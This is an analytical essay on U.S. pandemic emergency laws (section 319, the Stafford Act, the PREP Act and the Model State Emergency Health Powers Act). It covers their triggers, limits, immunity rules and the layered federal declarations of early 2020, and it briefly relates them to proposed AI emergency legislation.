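# Pandemic Emergency Statutes: Their COVID-19 Record and What It Suggests for AI Emergency Laws

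## Emergency powers enacted before the emergency

Pandemic emergency statutes let officials spend money quickly, waive ordinary rules, give orders to people and businesses, or protect companies from lawsuits during a disease outbreak. U.S. legislatures had passed the main ones well before COVID-19 arrived in 2020. The three federal ones are the Public Health Service Act, the Stafford Act, and the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act, or PREP Act. The Model State Emergency Health Powers Act (the Model Act) is a template that legal scholars drafted in 2001 for state legislatures to copy.

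When legislatures enact emergency powers in advance, they mostly use standby statutes, whose powers lie unused until an official makes a finding that the law specifies. The facts the official must find are called the trigger, and the formal act that activates the powers is called the declaration.

The design dates to 1792, when Congress let the president call out the militia against insurrections but required him first to issue a proclamation warning the insurgents to stop. Residents of western Pennsylvania, Virginia and the Carolinas were then resisting a federal tax on whiskey. George Washington issued a proclamation in August 1794, and when the resistance continued, he took command of the troops. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2019) traces to that episode the later pattern of Congress writing the power and the president announcing that he is using it.

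### Why legislatures act in advance

Article II of the Constitution gives the president no general emergency power, so a president who wants to act in a crisis usually needs a law from Congress (Elsea, Sykes and colleagues, *Emergency Authorities Under the National Emergencies Act*, 2020). A standby statute provides that authority in advance. Without one, a president must either wait for Congress or act and hope for its approval later. In the spring of 1861, with Congress out of session, Abraham Lincoln blockaded southern ports and ordered 22,714 more men into the regular army, although the Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies. In July he asked Congress to ratify these measures, "whether strictly legal or not", and it approved the troop increases.

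Funding raises the same problem. For most of American history, Congress decided case by case whether to pay for disaster relief, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Disaster Relief Fund* (2021). The Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Legislative History of the Role of the Federal Government in Disaster Assistance* counts 128 separate relief laws between 1803 and 1950. In 1948 Congress gave the president $500,000 for unspecified disasters, though it had one Midwestern flood in mind. The Disaster Relief Act of 1950 let the president declare disasters himself, after which federal agencies could send help without a new law for each one.

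Public health lawyers also argued that the existing laws were bad. Lawrence Gostin, the Georgetown law professor who led the drafting of the Model Act, made this case in *The Model State Emergency Health Powers Act* (2002). States had passed their disease statutes one epidemic at a time, so an official's powers could depend on which disease was spreading. When drug-resistant tuberculosis spread through large cities in the 1990s, many state statutes did not allow directly observed therapy, in which a health worker watches the patient take each dose. Almost no state required doctors to immediately report all the germs and toxins that federal experts considered critical bioterrorism threats. Some states barred their health departments from sharing data with neighboring states. A legislature can fix gaps like these in an ordinary session, but probably not in the second week of an outbreak.

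But legislators who write emergency powers in advance cannot foresee the event, so they tend to use broad language, which then stays in force for decades. The constitutional scholar Edward Corwin described emergencies as conditions too unstable or too rare for officials to handle "according to rule", yet a standby statute is an attempt to write rules for them. In the early 1970s, a Senate Special Committee found that nobody in Congress or the executive branch had a complete catalog of the emergency statutes. The committee published a list in 1973 with some 470 provisions.

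Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. A president who declares a national emergency must now name the powers he means to use, publish the declaration, and renew it every year or let it lapse. The act changed the paperwork more than it changed how presidents use emergency powers. Elsea and colleagues counted 36 national emergencies in effect in July 2020, some of which presidents had been renewing for decades.

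### What states can do and what Washington can do

American states have what lawyers call the police power, a general authority to make laws for the health, safety and welfare of their people. *The Roles of the State and Federal Governments in a Pandemic* (2020) says this power has "no federal analogue". A state can close restaurants or require masks because doing so protects health, as long as it respects constitutional rights, whereas Congress can act only under a specific power that the Constitution gives it.

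Congress usually bases health laws on its power to regulate commerce or its power to spend. The power to regulate commerce with foreign nations and among the states is the basis for federal quarantine, both at the border and for travel between states, as Cole (2020) explains in *Federal and State Quarantine and Isolation Authority*. It also covers products, and in 1948 the Supreme Court relied on it to uphold a federal ban on misbranded drugs. The power to spend lets Congress pay for vaccines, hospitals and state health departments, and attach conditions to the payments.

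How far these powers reach depends partly on political choice. Wiley (2020) notes that the Supreme Court has read both of them broadly, so Congress can legislate in areas that states have traditionally run. A president acting alone can do much less. The National Governors Association's *Memorandum on Scope of Federal Authority to Alter State Responses to COVID-19* (2020) advised governors that the president had no recognized authority to override their health orders, though he could pressure them indirectly by attaching conditions to federal funds.

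The response to COVID-19 largely followed this division. States and cities issued stay-at-home orders, limited gatherings, required masks and quarantined travelers, while the federal government provided guidance, technical help and a lot of money, as Shen (2021) describes in *Scope of CDC Authority Under Section 361*.

Some critics of the Model Act thought this division was outdated, at least for terrorism. They argued that if an anthrax or smallpox attack is a matter of national security, there is no need to expand the powers of fifty governors. Gostin agreed that federal authority mattered greatly in such an attack, but replied that state and local agencies would probably detect it first and respond throughout, so both levels needed sound law. His reply is persuasive, but it doesn't address what happens when the two levels disagree.

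### The four statutes

Congress passed the Public Health Service Act in 1944 as a general charter for federal health work. Section 319 allows the secretary of health and human services (HHS) to determine that a public health emergency exists. Section 361 allows the secretary to make regulations to keep disease from entering the country or crossing state lines, even without an emergency declaration. The secretary has delegated the section 361 power to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the HHS agency that deals with outbreaks, and to the Food and Drug Administration.

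The Stafford Act, which dates from 1974, governs federal aid to states, tribes and local governments overwhelmed by a disaster. The president can declare an "emergency" under it, in some cases without being asked. A governor or tribal leader must request a "major disaster" declaration, which opens a different but partly overlapping set of programs.

The PREP Act of 2005 lets the health secretary publish a declaration granting immunity from claims for losses caused by emergency drugs, vaccines, tests and devices. The immunity is meant to prevent the fear of being sued from deterring companies that make these products and clinics that use them. The secretary can publish the declaration before an emergency begins, as long as there is a credible risk of one.

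*The Model State Emergency Health Powers Act* (2001), by the Center for Law and the Public's Health, is a model text for states to adopt and has no legal force of its own. Under it, a governor could declare a public health emergency, and health officials could then take over property, test and vaccinate people, and isolate or quarantine them. The Center wrote it for states because they hold the police power.

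### Six parts of an emergency law

Bills that members of Congress introduced in July 2026 would create similar powers over artificial intelligence. Under one of them, the commerce secretary could suspend a frontier model (one of the most powerful AI models) on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). These bills are a reason to examine the record of the pandemic laws part by part, using six questions to separate the parts.

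1. Who declares? It may be a president, a cabinet secretary or a governor. Some laws also require someone else to ask first, as with major disasters.

2. On what trigger? The National Emergencies Act contains no definition of a national emergency. The Model Act's drafters went the other way. A governor needs an illness or an imminent threat of one, a cause that is either bioterrorism or a new or previously controlled agent, and a high probability of mass death, mass disability or widespread dangerous exposure.

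3. Which powers open? Some start automatically and others merely become available, a distinction that Lee, Lister and colleagues (2021) draw in *Federal Emergency and Major Disaster Declarations for the COVID-19 Pandemic*. After a major disaster declaration, for instance, certain small-business loans open by themselves, while the president still has to authorize most forms of aid.

4. For how long? A time limit means little without the rule for renewal, since an official who can renew alone and without limit can keep an emergency going indefinitely.

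5. Who can stop it? Under the Model Act a legislature can end the emergency at any time by majority vote, and judges can step in if the governor breaks the law's standards. Congress has a harder time with national emergencies. The 1976 law originally let it end one without the president's signature, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that legislative vetoes of that kind were unconstitutional. Congress now needs a joint resolution, which the president can veto, so in practice it is likely to need two-thirds of both houses.

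6. Who pays, and who is immune? Under the Model Act the state compensates the owner of a private infirmary that it takes over for patients. It owes nothing to the owner of a building that it closes or destroys as a health hazard. Gostin defended the difference on the ground that paying for every closure would deter officials from ordering any. People who exercise powers under the act are immune from lawsuits unless they commit gross negligence or willful misconduct.

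### Section 319, part by part

Section 319 is short enough to illustrate all six. The health secretary declares the emergency after consulting "such public health officials as may be necessary", which lets the secretary choose the advisers. The trigger is nearly circular. According to the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, the secretary must determine that a disease or disorder "presents a public health emergency" or that such an emergency "otherwise exists". Congress named significant outbreaks and bioterrorist attacks as examples, but set no number of cases or deaths and no test of severity.

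Section 319 opens milder powers than the Model Act, for which a trigger this loose would be alarming. HHS's preparedness office, ASPR, reads the secretary's power to "take such action as may be appropriate" as limited to actions consistent with the secretary's other legal authorities. The list in its *A Public Health Emergency Declaration* consists mostly of grants, contracts, investigations, temporary hiring, extended deadlines and waived program rules. Nothing on it lets the secretary close a business or confine a sick person. Some of the most valuable items, the waivers of Medicare and Medicaid requirements, ordinarily need a presidential declaration as well. When Elsea and colleagues searched federal law in July 2020 for powers tied to each kind of declaration, they found 16 sections for section 319, compared with 95 for the Stafford Act and 117 for a national emergency. Section 319's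 total can grow, because Congress can attach new benefits to a declaration already in force, as it did repeatedly in the relief acts of 2020 and 2021.

A determination lasts 90 days unless the secretary ends it sooner. The secretary can renew it any number of times "on the basis of the same or additional facts". Secretaries renewed determinations several times for the 2009 influenza pandemic and again for the Zika virus in 2016 and 2017. Congress first enacted a section on public health emergencies in 1983, replaced it in 2000, and added the 90-day limit only in June 2002, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Public health emergencies*.

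The same section also contains a stricter limit. A subsection that lets states temporarily reassign federally funded health workers expires on a fixed date unless Congress votes to extend it. Congress extended it eight times between September 2023 and February 2026, twice for less than two months. Lawmakers have therefore had to keep voting on a minor staffing rule, while a secretary can extend the emergency determination itself with a signature.

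Congress can do little to stop a determination. The secretary must notify Congress in writing within 48 hours of each determination or renewal, but the clause does not provide for a vote. Lawmakers who disagreed would have to pass an ordinary bill, which the president whose secretary made the determination could veto.

Section 319 created a Public Health Emergency Fund and authorized "such sums as may be necessary" for it, but the fund holds nothing until Congress appropriates money. A section 319 determination provides almost no immunity from liability. The one liability rule on ASPR's list covers certain registered volunteer health professionals during the first 90 days, and it mainly determines which state's liability law applies to them. To protect vaccine makers or pharmacies, the secretary has to issue a separate declaration under the PREP Act.

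## The Model State Emergency Health Powers Act, 2001–2019

The Model Act was an attempt to set out in one law the coercive powers that section 319 leaves to the states, along with limits on how officials could use them.

### Drafting after the anthrax letters

On October 4, 2001, doctors confirmed that a Florida man named Robert Stevens had inhalational anthrax. Someone had sent the spores through the mail, and five people died in the attacks. Within days the CDC's general counsel asked Gostin's Center for Law and the Public's Health, a joint project of Georgetown and Johns Hopkins universities, to draft a model emergency law for the states. The Center posted a first draft on October 23. Gostin says it rushed because governors and legislators wanted guidance quickly.

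The work had begun earlier. HHS (2001) announced on October 30 that the CDC had been leading the process for six months, and experts in public health and national security had met in Chicago that April to discuss state emergency powers and bioterrorism. Gostin was also drafting a broader public health code for a consortium of states, due in 2003. The team took much of the act's wording from existing statutes. According to notes in the text, the definition of an emergency came from Colorado, the power to take over hospitals from Georgia, and the quarantine provisions from California, New Hampshire and Connecticut. Gostin says the borrowing kept radical new powers out of the act and gave it political credibility.

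The public downloaded the October draft tens of thousands of times, and much of the response was hostile. The Center for Law and the Public's Health released a second draft on December 21. Its *Model State Emergency Health Powers Act Transmittal Letter* (2001) presented the new draft as a further basis for discussion, but that draft became the version states worked from.

Gostin describes three main changes between the October and December versions. Community groups had feared that officials would use the act against people with HIV or during an ordinary influenza epidemic, so the new definition of an emergency covered only bioterrorism and disease agents that were new or had once been under control. The December version also let a legislature end an emergency immediately by a simple majority, instead of having to wait 60 days and win a two-thirds vote. The drafters also say they removed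 the criminal penalties for refusing vaccination, treatment or isolation.

Critics found other changes cosmetic. Blevins (2002), writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, noted that the second draft had officials "manage" property and "protect" people, where the first had them "control" both. The new draft removed firearms and alcohol from the goods a state could ration but kept "other commodities". Blevins also noted that it extended the powers to local officials.

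The December text is less clear than Gostin's summary of it. In the copy that Gostin's center prepared for the CDC, the legislature can end an emergency "after sixty (60) days at any time from the date of original declaration", which looks like a half-finished edit. A copy of the *Model State Emergency Health Powers Act* (2001) on the website of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has the same date but omits the 60-day wording. This discrepancy may explain some of the argument that followed. Turley (2002), a law professor at George Washington University, warned that governors would have unchecked power for the first 60 days. *A Model for Medical Tyranny* (2002), an essay from the libertarian Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), made the same complaint eight months after the revision. Both were wrong about what the drafters intended, but someone reading the CDC's copy could have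 reached the same conclusion in good faith.

The criminal penalties did not vanish either. Under the December text, it is still a misdemeanor to disobey the rules of isolation or quarantine.

### Declaring and ending an emergency

The three-part trigger for a governor's declaration is looser than it sounds. The governor need only believe the cause is bioterrorism or a new or returning agent. The definition depends on a "large number" of deaths or disabilities but gives no figure. The drafters also put natural disasters, chemical releases and nuclear accidents in brackets as optional causes, so a state could turn the act into a general disaster law. COVID-19, a new virus that killed a great many people, would have met the definition without any of the optional causes.

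Before declaring an emergency, the governor must consult the state's public health authority, except "when the situation calls for prompt and timely action". Gostin says this exception covers cases where delay would endanger the public's health. The Act's wording is broader, since nearly every emergency calls for prompt action. The declaration must state the nature of the emergency, the area, the conditions that caused it and the agency in charge.

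A declaration lets the governor suspend both agency rules and statutes on how the state conducts its business where following them strictly would hinder the response. The governor can also move staff between departments, mobilize the National Guard, and draw on any available state fund up to a yearly limit that each state's legislature sets.

The emergency expires after 30 days. The governor can renew it any number of times, for 30 days each, but must meet the original standard each time. The act lets the legislature end the emergency only if both chambers find that the illness does not pose, or no longer poses, a high probability of mass harm, a condition that Gostin's account leaves out. On a strict reading, lawmakers who agree that the disease is dangerous but think the governor is handling it badly cannot use this power. The governor also does not have to call the legislature into session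 after declaring an emergency, which matters because many state legislatures meet for only part of the year.

### Property, testing and quarantine

Health officials can close or evacuate any facility, and destroy any contaminated material, that they have reasonable cause to believe may endanger public health. They can take immediate possession of buildings, vehicles, fuel, food and clothing that they reasonably need for the response. They can require a hospital to admit patients as a condition of keeping its license, or take over its management until the emergency ends. They can ration medicines when supplies run short, giving preference to health workers, disaster staff and mortuary staff, but they may not hoard medicines that other affected states need.

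Officials can also examine, test, vaccinate and treat people. The act bars any test, vaccine or treatment that is reasonably likely to cause the person serious harm. If someone refuses vaccination for reasons of health, religion or conscience, officials can isolate or quarantine that person to prevent the disease from spreading. Isolation is for people who are infected or probably infected, and quarantine is for people who may have been exposed but show no symptoms. The state can require doctors and nurses to help with vaccination and treatment as a condition of their licenses.

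Officials normally petition a court before confining anyone. If waiting would significantly jeopardize efforts to stop transmission, they can confine a person or group by written directive and file the petition within ten days. The court then has five days to hold a hearing, which it can postpone by up to ten more in extraordinary circumstances. So a person could spend up to 15 days in quarantine before a hearing, or 25 if the court postpones it.

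A confined person can challenge the order faster by applying for release. The judge must rule on the application within 48 hours. If the judge grants it, a hearing follows within 24 hours, although officials can ask for more time and the person stays confined meanwhile. The state pays for a lawyer if the person has none. To keep someone confined, officials must show that confinement is more likely than not reasonably necessary to limit the spread of disease. A court order lasts at most 30 days, and officials can return to court for another 30.

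The act also requires officials to use the least restrictive means necessary, which can be confinement at home, and to provide food, medical care and a way to communicate with people outside. Officials must release anyone who no longer poses a substantial risk of infecting others.

### Immunity and compensation

The immunity clauses protect different people to different degrees:

| Who has protection | When it fails |
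|---|---|
| State and local governments | No stated exception |
| The governor and other officials | Gross negligence or willful misconduct |
| Contractors working under the state's direction | Gross negligence or willful misconduct |
| People and companies that help or advise at the state's request | Gross negligence or willful misconduct |
| Health workers whom the state brings in from elsewhere | Reckless disregard for a patient's life or health |
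| Owners who lend premises as shelter without payment | Anything worse than negligence |

A private company also loses its protection if it helped cause the emergency. The drafters wanted officials and health professionals to do their jobs without fear of unwarranted lawsuits. But none of these rows clearly covers a hospital that treats patients on the state's orders. Such a hospital has no contract, and a judge would have to decide whether an order counts as a request.

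The compensation clauses cover only property. When the state takes property for its own use, it pays what it would pay under eminent domain, the ordinary procedure for compulsory purchase. For medicines and medical supplies, however, it owes only the cost of production.

The act also provides no compensation for people injured by a vaccine or treatment. They cannot sue the state, and they can sue an official or a contractor only over gross negligence or worse. This is a moral problem, and it can also discourage vaccination. Richards and Rathbun (2003) reported in *Legislative Alternatives to the Model State Emergency Health Powers Act (MSEHPA)* that health workers were refusing smallpox vaccination because the program's planners had not provided for injuries. Congress paired immunity with a compensation fund when it passed the PREP Act in 2005.

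### The critics and the drafters' replies

George Annas, a health law scholar at Boston University, attacked the act in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in April 2002, placing it with secret military tribunals among the "dangerous proposals" that followed September 11. The Association of American Physicians and Surgeons, a libertarian doctors' group, said it "turns governors into dictators". Food, transportation, drug and health care companies lobbied against having to share data or hand over goods. In California Healthline's *Model Public Health Legislation Raises Privacy Concerns*, Sandy Bourne of the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of free-market state legislators, objected to the act's limits on firearms and to the taking of clothing and livestock.

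Many critics thought that a governor could declare an emergency too easily. Turley objected that an "imminent threat" posing "a substantial risk" would be enough, and the ACLU's New York chapter also criticized the trigger, according to *The Proposed Model State Emergency Health Powers Act* (Lagay, 2004). Gostin replied that the drafters had set demanding conditions and turned down senior federal and state officials who wanted a lower threshold. The December definition is stricter than the one Turley attacked, because it requires a high probability of mass harm. Still, nobody outside the governor's office has to agree that the conditions exist before the powers take effect.

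The ACLU's *Q&A On the Model State Emergency Health Powers Act* criticizes the act for lacking checks and balances and calls it a throwback to an era before basic legal protections for fairness. Gostin argues that legislators and judges can both correct a governor who gets it wrong. He has the better of the argument on quarantine, because the act provides for lawyers and hearings, which few people could read as a throwback. He is less convincing on the emergency declaration. No clause provides for a court to review it, so a challenger would have to rely on the state's ordinary law. Businesses are in a worse position. Under the act, officials should, where practicable, start court proceedings before they destroy property, but an owner whose premises they close has no right to a hearing or compensation.

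Annas also argued that coercion was unnecessary. People had behaved well on their own after September 11 and the anthrax letters, and he saw no reason to expect resistance in the next attack. Gostin agreed that most people would cooperate, and that the HIV epidemic had shown how respect for individual freedom can help public health. But he thought a state needs some compulsory power over the few who refuse. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so nobody had asked large numbers of exposed people to stay home for weeks, and the events of 2001 cannot show whether they would have complied.

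Gostin adds that the act never allows officials to vaccinate, test or treat anyone by force, and that people who refuse can at most be confined. This is a fair inference from the clauses on refusal, but the act does not explicitly forbid force, and another clause requires officials to use "every available means" to prevent transmission. Even on Gostin's reading, having to choose between a vaccine and quarantine puts a lot of pressure on someone with a conscientious objection.

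Annas argued that officials who can use force arbitrarily and escape liability for it violate medical ethics and democratic principles. The immunity provision's exception for gross negligence partly addresses his objection as it applies to officials, but it does not help someone who wants to sue the state.

Richards and Rathbun, a lawyer and a physician at Louisiana State University, made nearly the opposite criticism, that the act gave health departments too little flexibility. A traditional statute might say only that the department can protect the public's health, and courts had generally read such statutes broadly. They argued that spelling out powers and procedures in detail also creates limits, which a legislature may not return to fix after it loses interest in bioterrorism. They preferred broad statutes with the details left to regulations, which agencies can revise as they learn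 more about a threat.

They also thought that the act would conflict with existing state laws. When Nebraska's legislature considered it, the state's emergency preparedness director pointed out that Nebraska, like other states, had passed detailed emergency laws in the mid-1990s. In their view, the real weaknesses were money, training and a shortage of lawyers who understood public health. They also argued that judges would never block action against a serious outbreak, whatever the statute said. That was too confident, since the supreme courts of Wisconsin and Michigan both ruled against statewide COVID-19 orders in 2020. But their point about resources is hard to dismiss, because a health department can't make much use of its quarantine power if it can't feed the people it confines.

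Gostin, Turley, and Richards and Rathbun agree that states already had most of these powers. If so, the act's main contribution is the conditions it puts on them. Gostin considers these conditions a gain for liberty, and he says the Center agreed to draft the act because frightened governments acting alone might have written harsher laws. Richards and Rathbun consider the required procedures a burden that slows health departments down, so no redraft could have satisfied both them and the ACLU.

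### Counting the states that adopted it

Gostin reported that by October 1, 2002, legislators had introduced bills based on the act in 36 states and the District of Columbia. He wrote in one place that 20 states and the District "have enacted or are expected to shortly enact" a version of the act, but elsewhere in the same paper that they had already passed bills. The following May, Gostin (2003) told a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of the Center for Law and the Public's Health* that 39 states and the District had introduced bills, and 22 states and the District had passed laws.

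These figures show that the act was influential, but they don't show how many states adopted it in full. Gostin counts bills based on it "in whole or part", and the list of 20 covers any legislation "influenced by" it, so a state that borrowed a definition would count the same as one that copied the quarantine procedures. Neither total can support a claim that 22 states enacted the act. *USA Today* reported in July 2002 that many states had rejected it, which is consistent with Gostin's numbers if legislatures were taking only the parts they liked.

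The act also borrowed from the states. Its definition of a public health emergency came from Colorado, which is on neither of Gostin's 2002 lists. Its power to take over hospitals came from Georgia, which is on the list of 20, so a similar clause in Georgia law might be older than the act.

Of the five most populous states at the time, only Florida was on the list of 20. California, New York and Illinois had bills but no law, and Texas did not appear at all. When COVID-19 arrived, a governor's powers therefore depended on which parts of the act, if any, the legislature had adopted, and on the state's older disaster and quarantine laws.

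## January to March 2020: how the federal declarations were layered

Federal emergency laws, unlike governors' powers, were the same across the country, but no single declaration activated all of them. Between January 31 and March 13, 2020, Health Secretary Alex Azar and President Donald Trump issued five declarations, each with its own legal basis.

| Date signed | Law | Official | Trigger | What it opened |
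|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 31, backdated to January 27 | Public Health Service Act, section 319 | Health secretary | A public health emergency exists | Grants, contracts, staffing and waived deadlines |
| February 4 | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, section 564 | Health secretary | An actual or potential public health emergency that could affect national security or the health and security of Americans abroad | Emergency authorization of unapproved tests, and later of other products |
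| March 10, backdated to February 4 | PREP Act | Health secretary | A public health emergency or a credible risk of one | Immunity from lawsuits over medical products |
| March 13, backdated to March 1 | National Emergencies Act | President | No definition in the act | Waivers of Medicare and Medicaid rules, with section 319; later, seven other powers |
| March 13 | Stafford Act, section 501(b) | President | Federal help needed in an emergency that is primarily a federal responsibility | Disaster aid for emergency protective measures |

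### The public health emergency of January 31

The World Health Organization (WHO) learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China, on December 31, 2019. The first American case was reported on January 21. On January 30 the WHO declared an international emergency, and Azar made his section 319 determination the next day.

Azar's (2020) determination under section 319 is one sentence long. He cited "confirmed cases" of the new virus, wrote that he had consulted public health officials "as necessary", and determined that an emergency "exists and has existed since January 27, 2020, nationwide". He did not give a number of cases or name the officials, and section 319 did not require him to. The 48-hour deadline for notifying Congress and the 90-day limit on the determination applied.

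On the same day, Azar said the risk to Americans "remains low", according to Healio's *US declares its own public health emergency over coronavirus* (2020). Section 319 has no clause for emergencies that are merely possible, but HHS interprets it generously. The secretary can act on conditions that exist before an outbreak, or before a hurricane reaches land, according to ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Declaration Q&As*. A governor who thought the risk was low could not easily have declared an emergency under the Model Act, which requires a high probability of mass harm. The loose federal trigger was therefore an advantage in January, when the virus had barely begun to spread in the United States.

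The determination released almost no money, however. In June 2019 Congress had amended the U.S. Code to let the secretary use the Public Health Emergency Fund for potential as well as actual emergencies, but the fund had no balance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of U.S. Domestic Response to the 2019 Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV)* (2020).

Azar had already made $105 million available on January 25, six days before the determination, from the Infectious Diseases Rapid Response Reserve Fund, which Congress had created for the CDC in 2018. He could use the fund after either a section 319 determination or a finding that an outbreak had significant potential to occur and to threaten national security or Americans' health, and he relied on the second. Together with up to $30 million he had previously committed to the response to an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic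 of Congo, the $105 million would use up the whole reserve. On February 2, HHS reportedly told Congress that it planned to move up to $136 million more, using the secretary's ordinary power to transfer funds.

The restrictions on people's movements came from other laws. On January 31 Trump used immigration law to bar entry to most foreign nationals who had been in China in the previous 14 days. From February 2, people returning from China had to arrive at one of 11 airports. Those who had been in Hubei province, where Wuhan is, generally faced up to 14 days in federal quarantine under section 361 of the Public Health Service Act. The Congressional Research Service noted that the entry ban and the quarantine did not depend on Azar's determination, and that the determination could not have authorized them.

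Much of the ordinary work of responding to an outbreak didn't depend on the determination either. According to ASPR, the secretary can fund research, help states suppress disease, send out federal medical teams and distribute supplies from the national stockpile without a public health emergency. The determination's most immediate practical effect was probably to let states ask to reassign health workers whose salaries came from federal grants. Its larger effects came later, when Trump and Congress used it as a condition for other measures.

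### Authorizing the first test

Doctors had no approved test for the new virus. Normally a company must get Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval, which can take years, before selling a new test, drug or vaccine. Section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act provides a faster route, called an emergency use authorization.

HHS's *Determination of Public Health Emergency* (2020) sets out three steps for emergency use authorization. First, the homeland security secretary must identify a possible attack, the defense secretary a military emergency, or the health secretary a public health emergency that involves a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent. The health secretary then declares that circumstances justify the emergency use of a type of product. Finally, the FDA can authorize individual products that meet its criteria, including that no adequate approved alternative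 is available.

The CDC submitted its test to the FDA on February 3. On February 4, Azar identified the threat and issued a declaration that covered only diagnostic tests, and the FDA authorized the CDC's test. This allowed qualified laboratories outside the CDC to use the test, which only the CDC's own laboratories had used until then.

To cover other kinds of product, Azar issued further declarations based on the same February 4 finding. One of them, HHS's *Emergency Use Authorization Declaration* (2020), extended the process to medical devices on March 24. Reusing the finding meant he did not have to prove the emergency again each time, but he did have to decide separately which products it justified covering.

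The February 4 finding is legally separate from the January 31 determination, although both use the words "public health emergency". The secretary once needed a section 319 determination before using section 564, but Congress removed this requirement in 2013, and HHS noted the removal in a footnote. Azar could therefore have made the CDC's test eligible for emergency use authorization without using section 319.

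### Immunity for the companies, five weeks later

On March 10 Azar issued a PREP Act declaration that protected the makers, distributors and users of COVID-19 tests, drugs, vaccines and devices from most lawsuits. He made it retroactive to February 4, the day of the first emergency authorization.

Azar could have issued the PREP Act declaration weeks earlier, since the Act requires only a credible risk and no section 319 determination. Backdating it solved the legal problem for companies that had already started work, but came too late for any company that had decided in February not to make a test for fear of being sued. It is unclear whether any company did so.

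### Two presidential declarations in one day

On March 13, Trump declared a national emergency "beginning March 1, 2020", citing 1,645 infections in 47 states as of March 12. *Proclamation declaring national emergency concerning novel coronavirus disease COVID 19 outbreak* (Trump, 2020) invoked only one power, the health secretary's authority to waive Medicare and Medicaid rules.

Lee and colleagues list seven more powers that Trump invoked over the next five weeks. One let the military call up reservists without their consent, and four concerned Coast Guard staffing. The other two allowed advance payments to Department of Veterans Affairs contractors and gave importers extra time to pay customs duties. None of them let the president order the public to stay home. Before Trump, only Barack Obama had declared a national emergency over a disease, the 2009 influenza pandemic.

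The Stafford Act declaration was more unusual. A governor or tribal leader normally asks for one after finding that local resources are not enough. Section 501(b) lets the president act without a request if the emergency is primarily a federal responsibility. Presidents had used this power for damage to federal property, as in the 1995 bombing of the federal building in Oklahoma City, but never for the whole country.

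In *Letter President Donald J Trump emergency determination Stafford Act*, Trump argued that the federal government had "preeminent responsibility" for a nationwide pandemic that began abroad, citing its control of the borders, its authority over foreign and interstate commerce, and the CDC's quarantine powers. This is a reasonable account of how the virus arrived, but it fits the later response less well, because states issued most of the orders that restricted daily life. The argument probably drew little opposition because Trump was using it to offer help. By his count, 32 states had already declared emergencies.

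The declaration let the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) pay for emergency protective measures that other federal laws did not cover, while HHS remained in charge of the response. Trump announced a single nationwide emergency, but it consisted of 57 separate declarations for states, territories and the District of Columbia, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Declarations of Emergency for COVID-19*. Trump also invited governors to request major disaster declarations, which would make more aid available.

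Of the two presidential declarations, the national emergency makes powers available across many areas of federal law but has no dedicated funding. The Stafford Act emergency gives access to the Disaster Relief Fund, but only for the kinds of help the act describes. Unlike a national emergency, a Stafford Act declaration has no expiry date, although the aid provided under it does expire.

### Why Medicare waivers needed two declarations

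Medicare and Medicaid are the public insurance programs for older, disabled and low-income Americans. Hospitals must follow detailed rules to be paid by these programs. A critical access hospital, for example, can have no more than 25 beds and must limit patients' stays to 96 hours. In a pandemic such a hospital might need more beds, and section 1135 of the Social Security Act lets the health secretary waive the bed limit so that the hospital still gets paid.

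The secretary cannot do this alone. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority to waive requirements during national emergencies*, two declarations must cover the same place at the same time:

1. The health secretary must have determined under section 319 that a public health emergency exists.
2. The president must have declared an emergency or disaster under either the National Emergencies Act or the Stafford Act.

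The secretary must then notify Congress in writing at least two days before using the power. The secretary must specify in the notice which rules, providers and area the waiver covers and how long it will last, and must certify that the waiver is necessary.

Azar had met the first condition on January 31, and Trump met the second on March 13. Azar signed the waiver document the same day. It took effect at 6 p.m. on March 15, according to the National Law Review's *HHS Issues Section 1135 Waiver, and CMS Issues Blanket Waivers* (2020), and applied retroactively to March 1. That was the earliest date possible, because a waiver can go back only to when both emergencies were in effect, and Trump had dated his from March 1.

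Signing the document did not automatically suspend every rule it listed. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the HHS agency that runs the two programs, normally considers hospitals' requests one at a time. In March 2020 it also issued blanket waivers covering whole classes of providers. Hooper Lundy's *Section 1135 waivers issued following president's emergency declaration* reported that the bed and length-of-stay limits were among the rules the agency lifted.

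Some of the rules that section 1135 covers protect patients, so Congress limited the waivers. The secretary can waive penalties for a hospital that transfers an emergency patient before stabilizing them, but only if the hospital does not discriminate by ability to pay. Waivers of certain privacy penalties end 72 hours after a hospital activates its disaster plan. Most other waivers last 60 days, and the secretary can extend them. All waivers end if either of the two declarations ends. A waiver of licensing rules affects only federal payment, so each state still decides whether a doctor licensed elsewhere can practice there.

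Either of Trump's declarations would have been enough for the waivers. Azar cited the national emergency, but the Stafford Act emergency declared the same day also covered every state. The national emergency proclamation at first invoked only section 1135, so it was not strictly necessary that day. It did add an explicit start date of March 1 and the option of using other powers later.

Congress had already made an exception for telehealth (medical appointments by video or phone). A March 6 law let Azar waive Medicare's telehealth restrictions with only the section 319 determination. The exception applied only to that emergency, because the law identified Azar's determination by its title and date. In another pandemic, the secretary would also need a presidential declaration to waive the telehealth restrictions, unless Congress acted again.

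### Delay, confusion and limits

Six weeks passed between Azar's determination and Trump's proclamation, and during that time Azar could not issue section 1135 waivers for anything except telehealth. The requirement for both declarations made this delay possible but did not force it. Trump could have signed a declaration on January 31, and the only waiting period in section 1135 is the two days' notice to Congress.

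The delay probably did limited harm in February, when the Congressional Research Service judged that the virus had not spread widely enough to call for a broad response from the health system. It may have done more harm in early March. Making the waivers retroactive protected hospitals that had already broken a rule, but it did not help patients whom hospitals had turned away to obey one. Such patients were probably few, since there were fewer than 2,000 known infections nationwide by March 12, but there could be many in a faster outbreak.

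The delay in testing during those weeks was more damaging and had little to do with the number of declarations. Azar and the FDA cleared the CDC's test in a day, but many of the first kits did not work. Until February 29, the FDA did not let other laboratories use their own tests while they awaited authorization.

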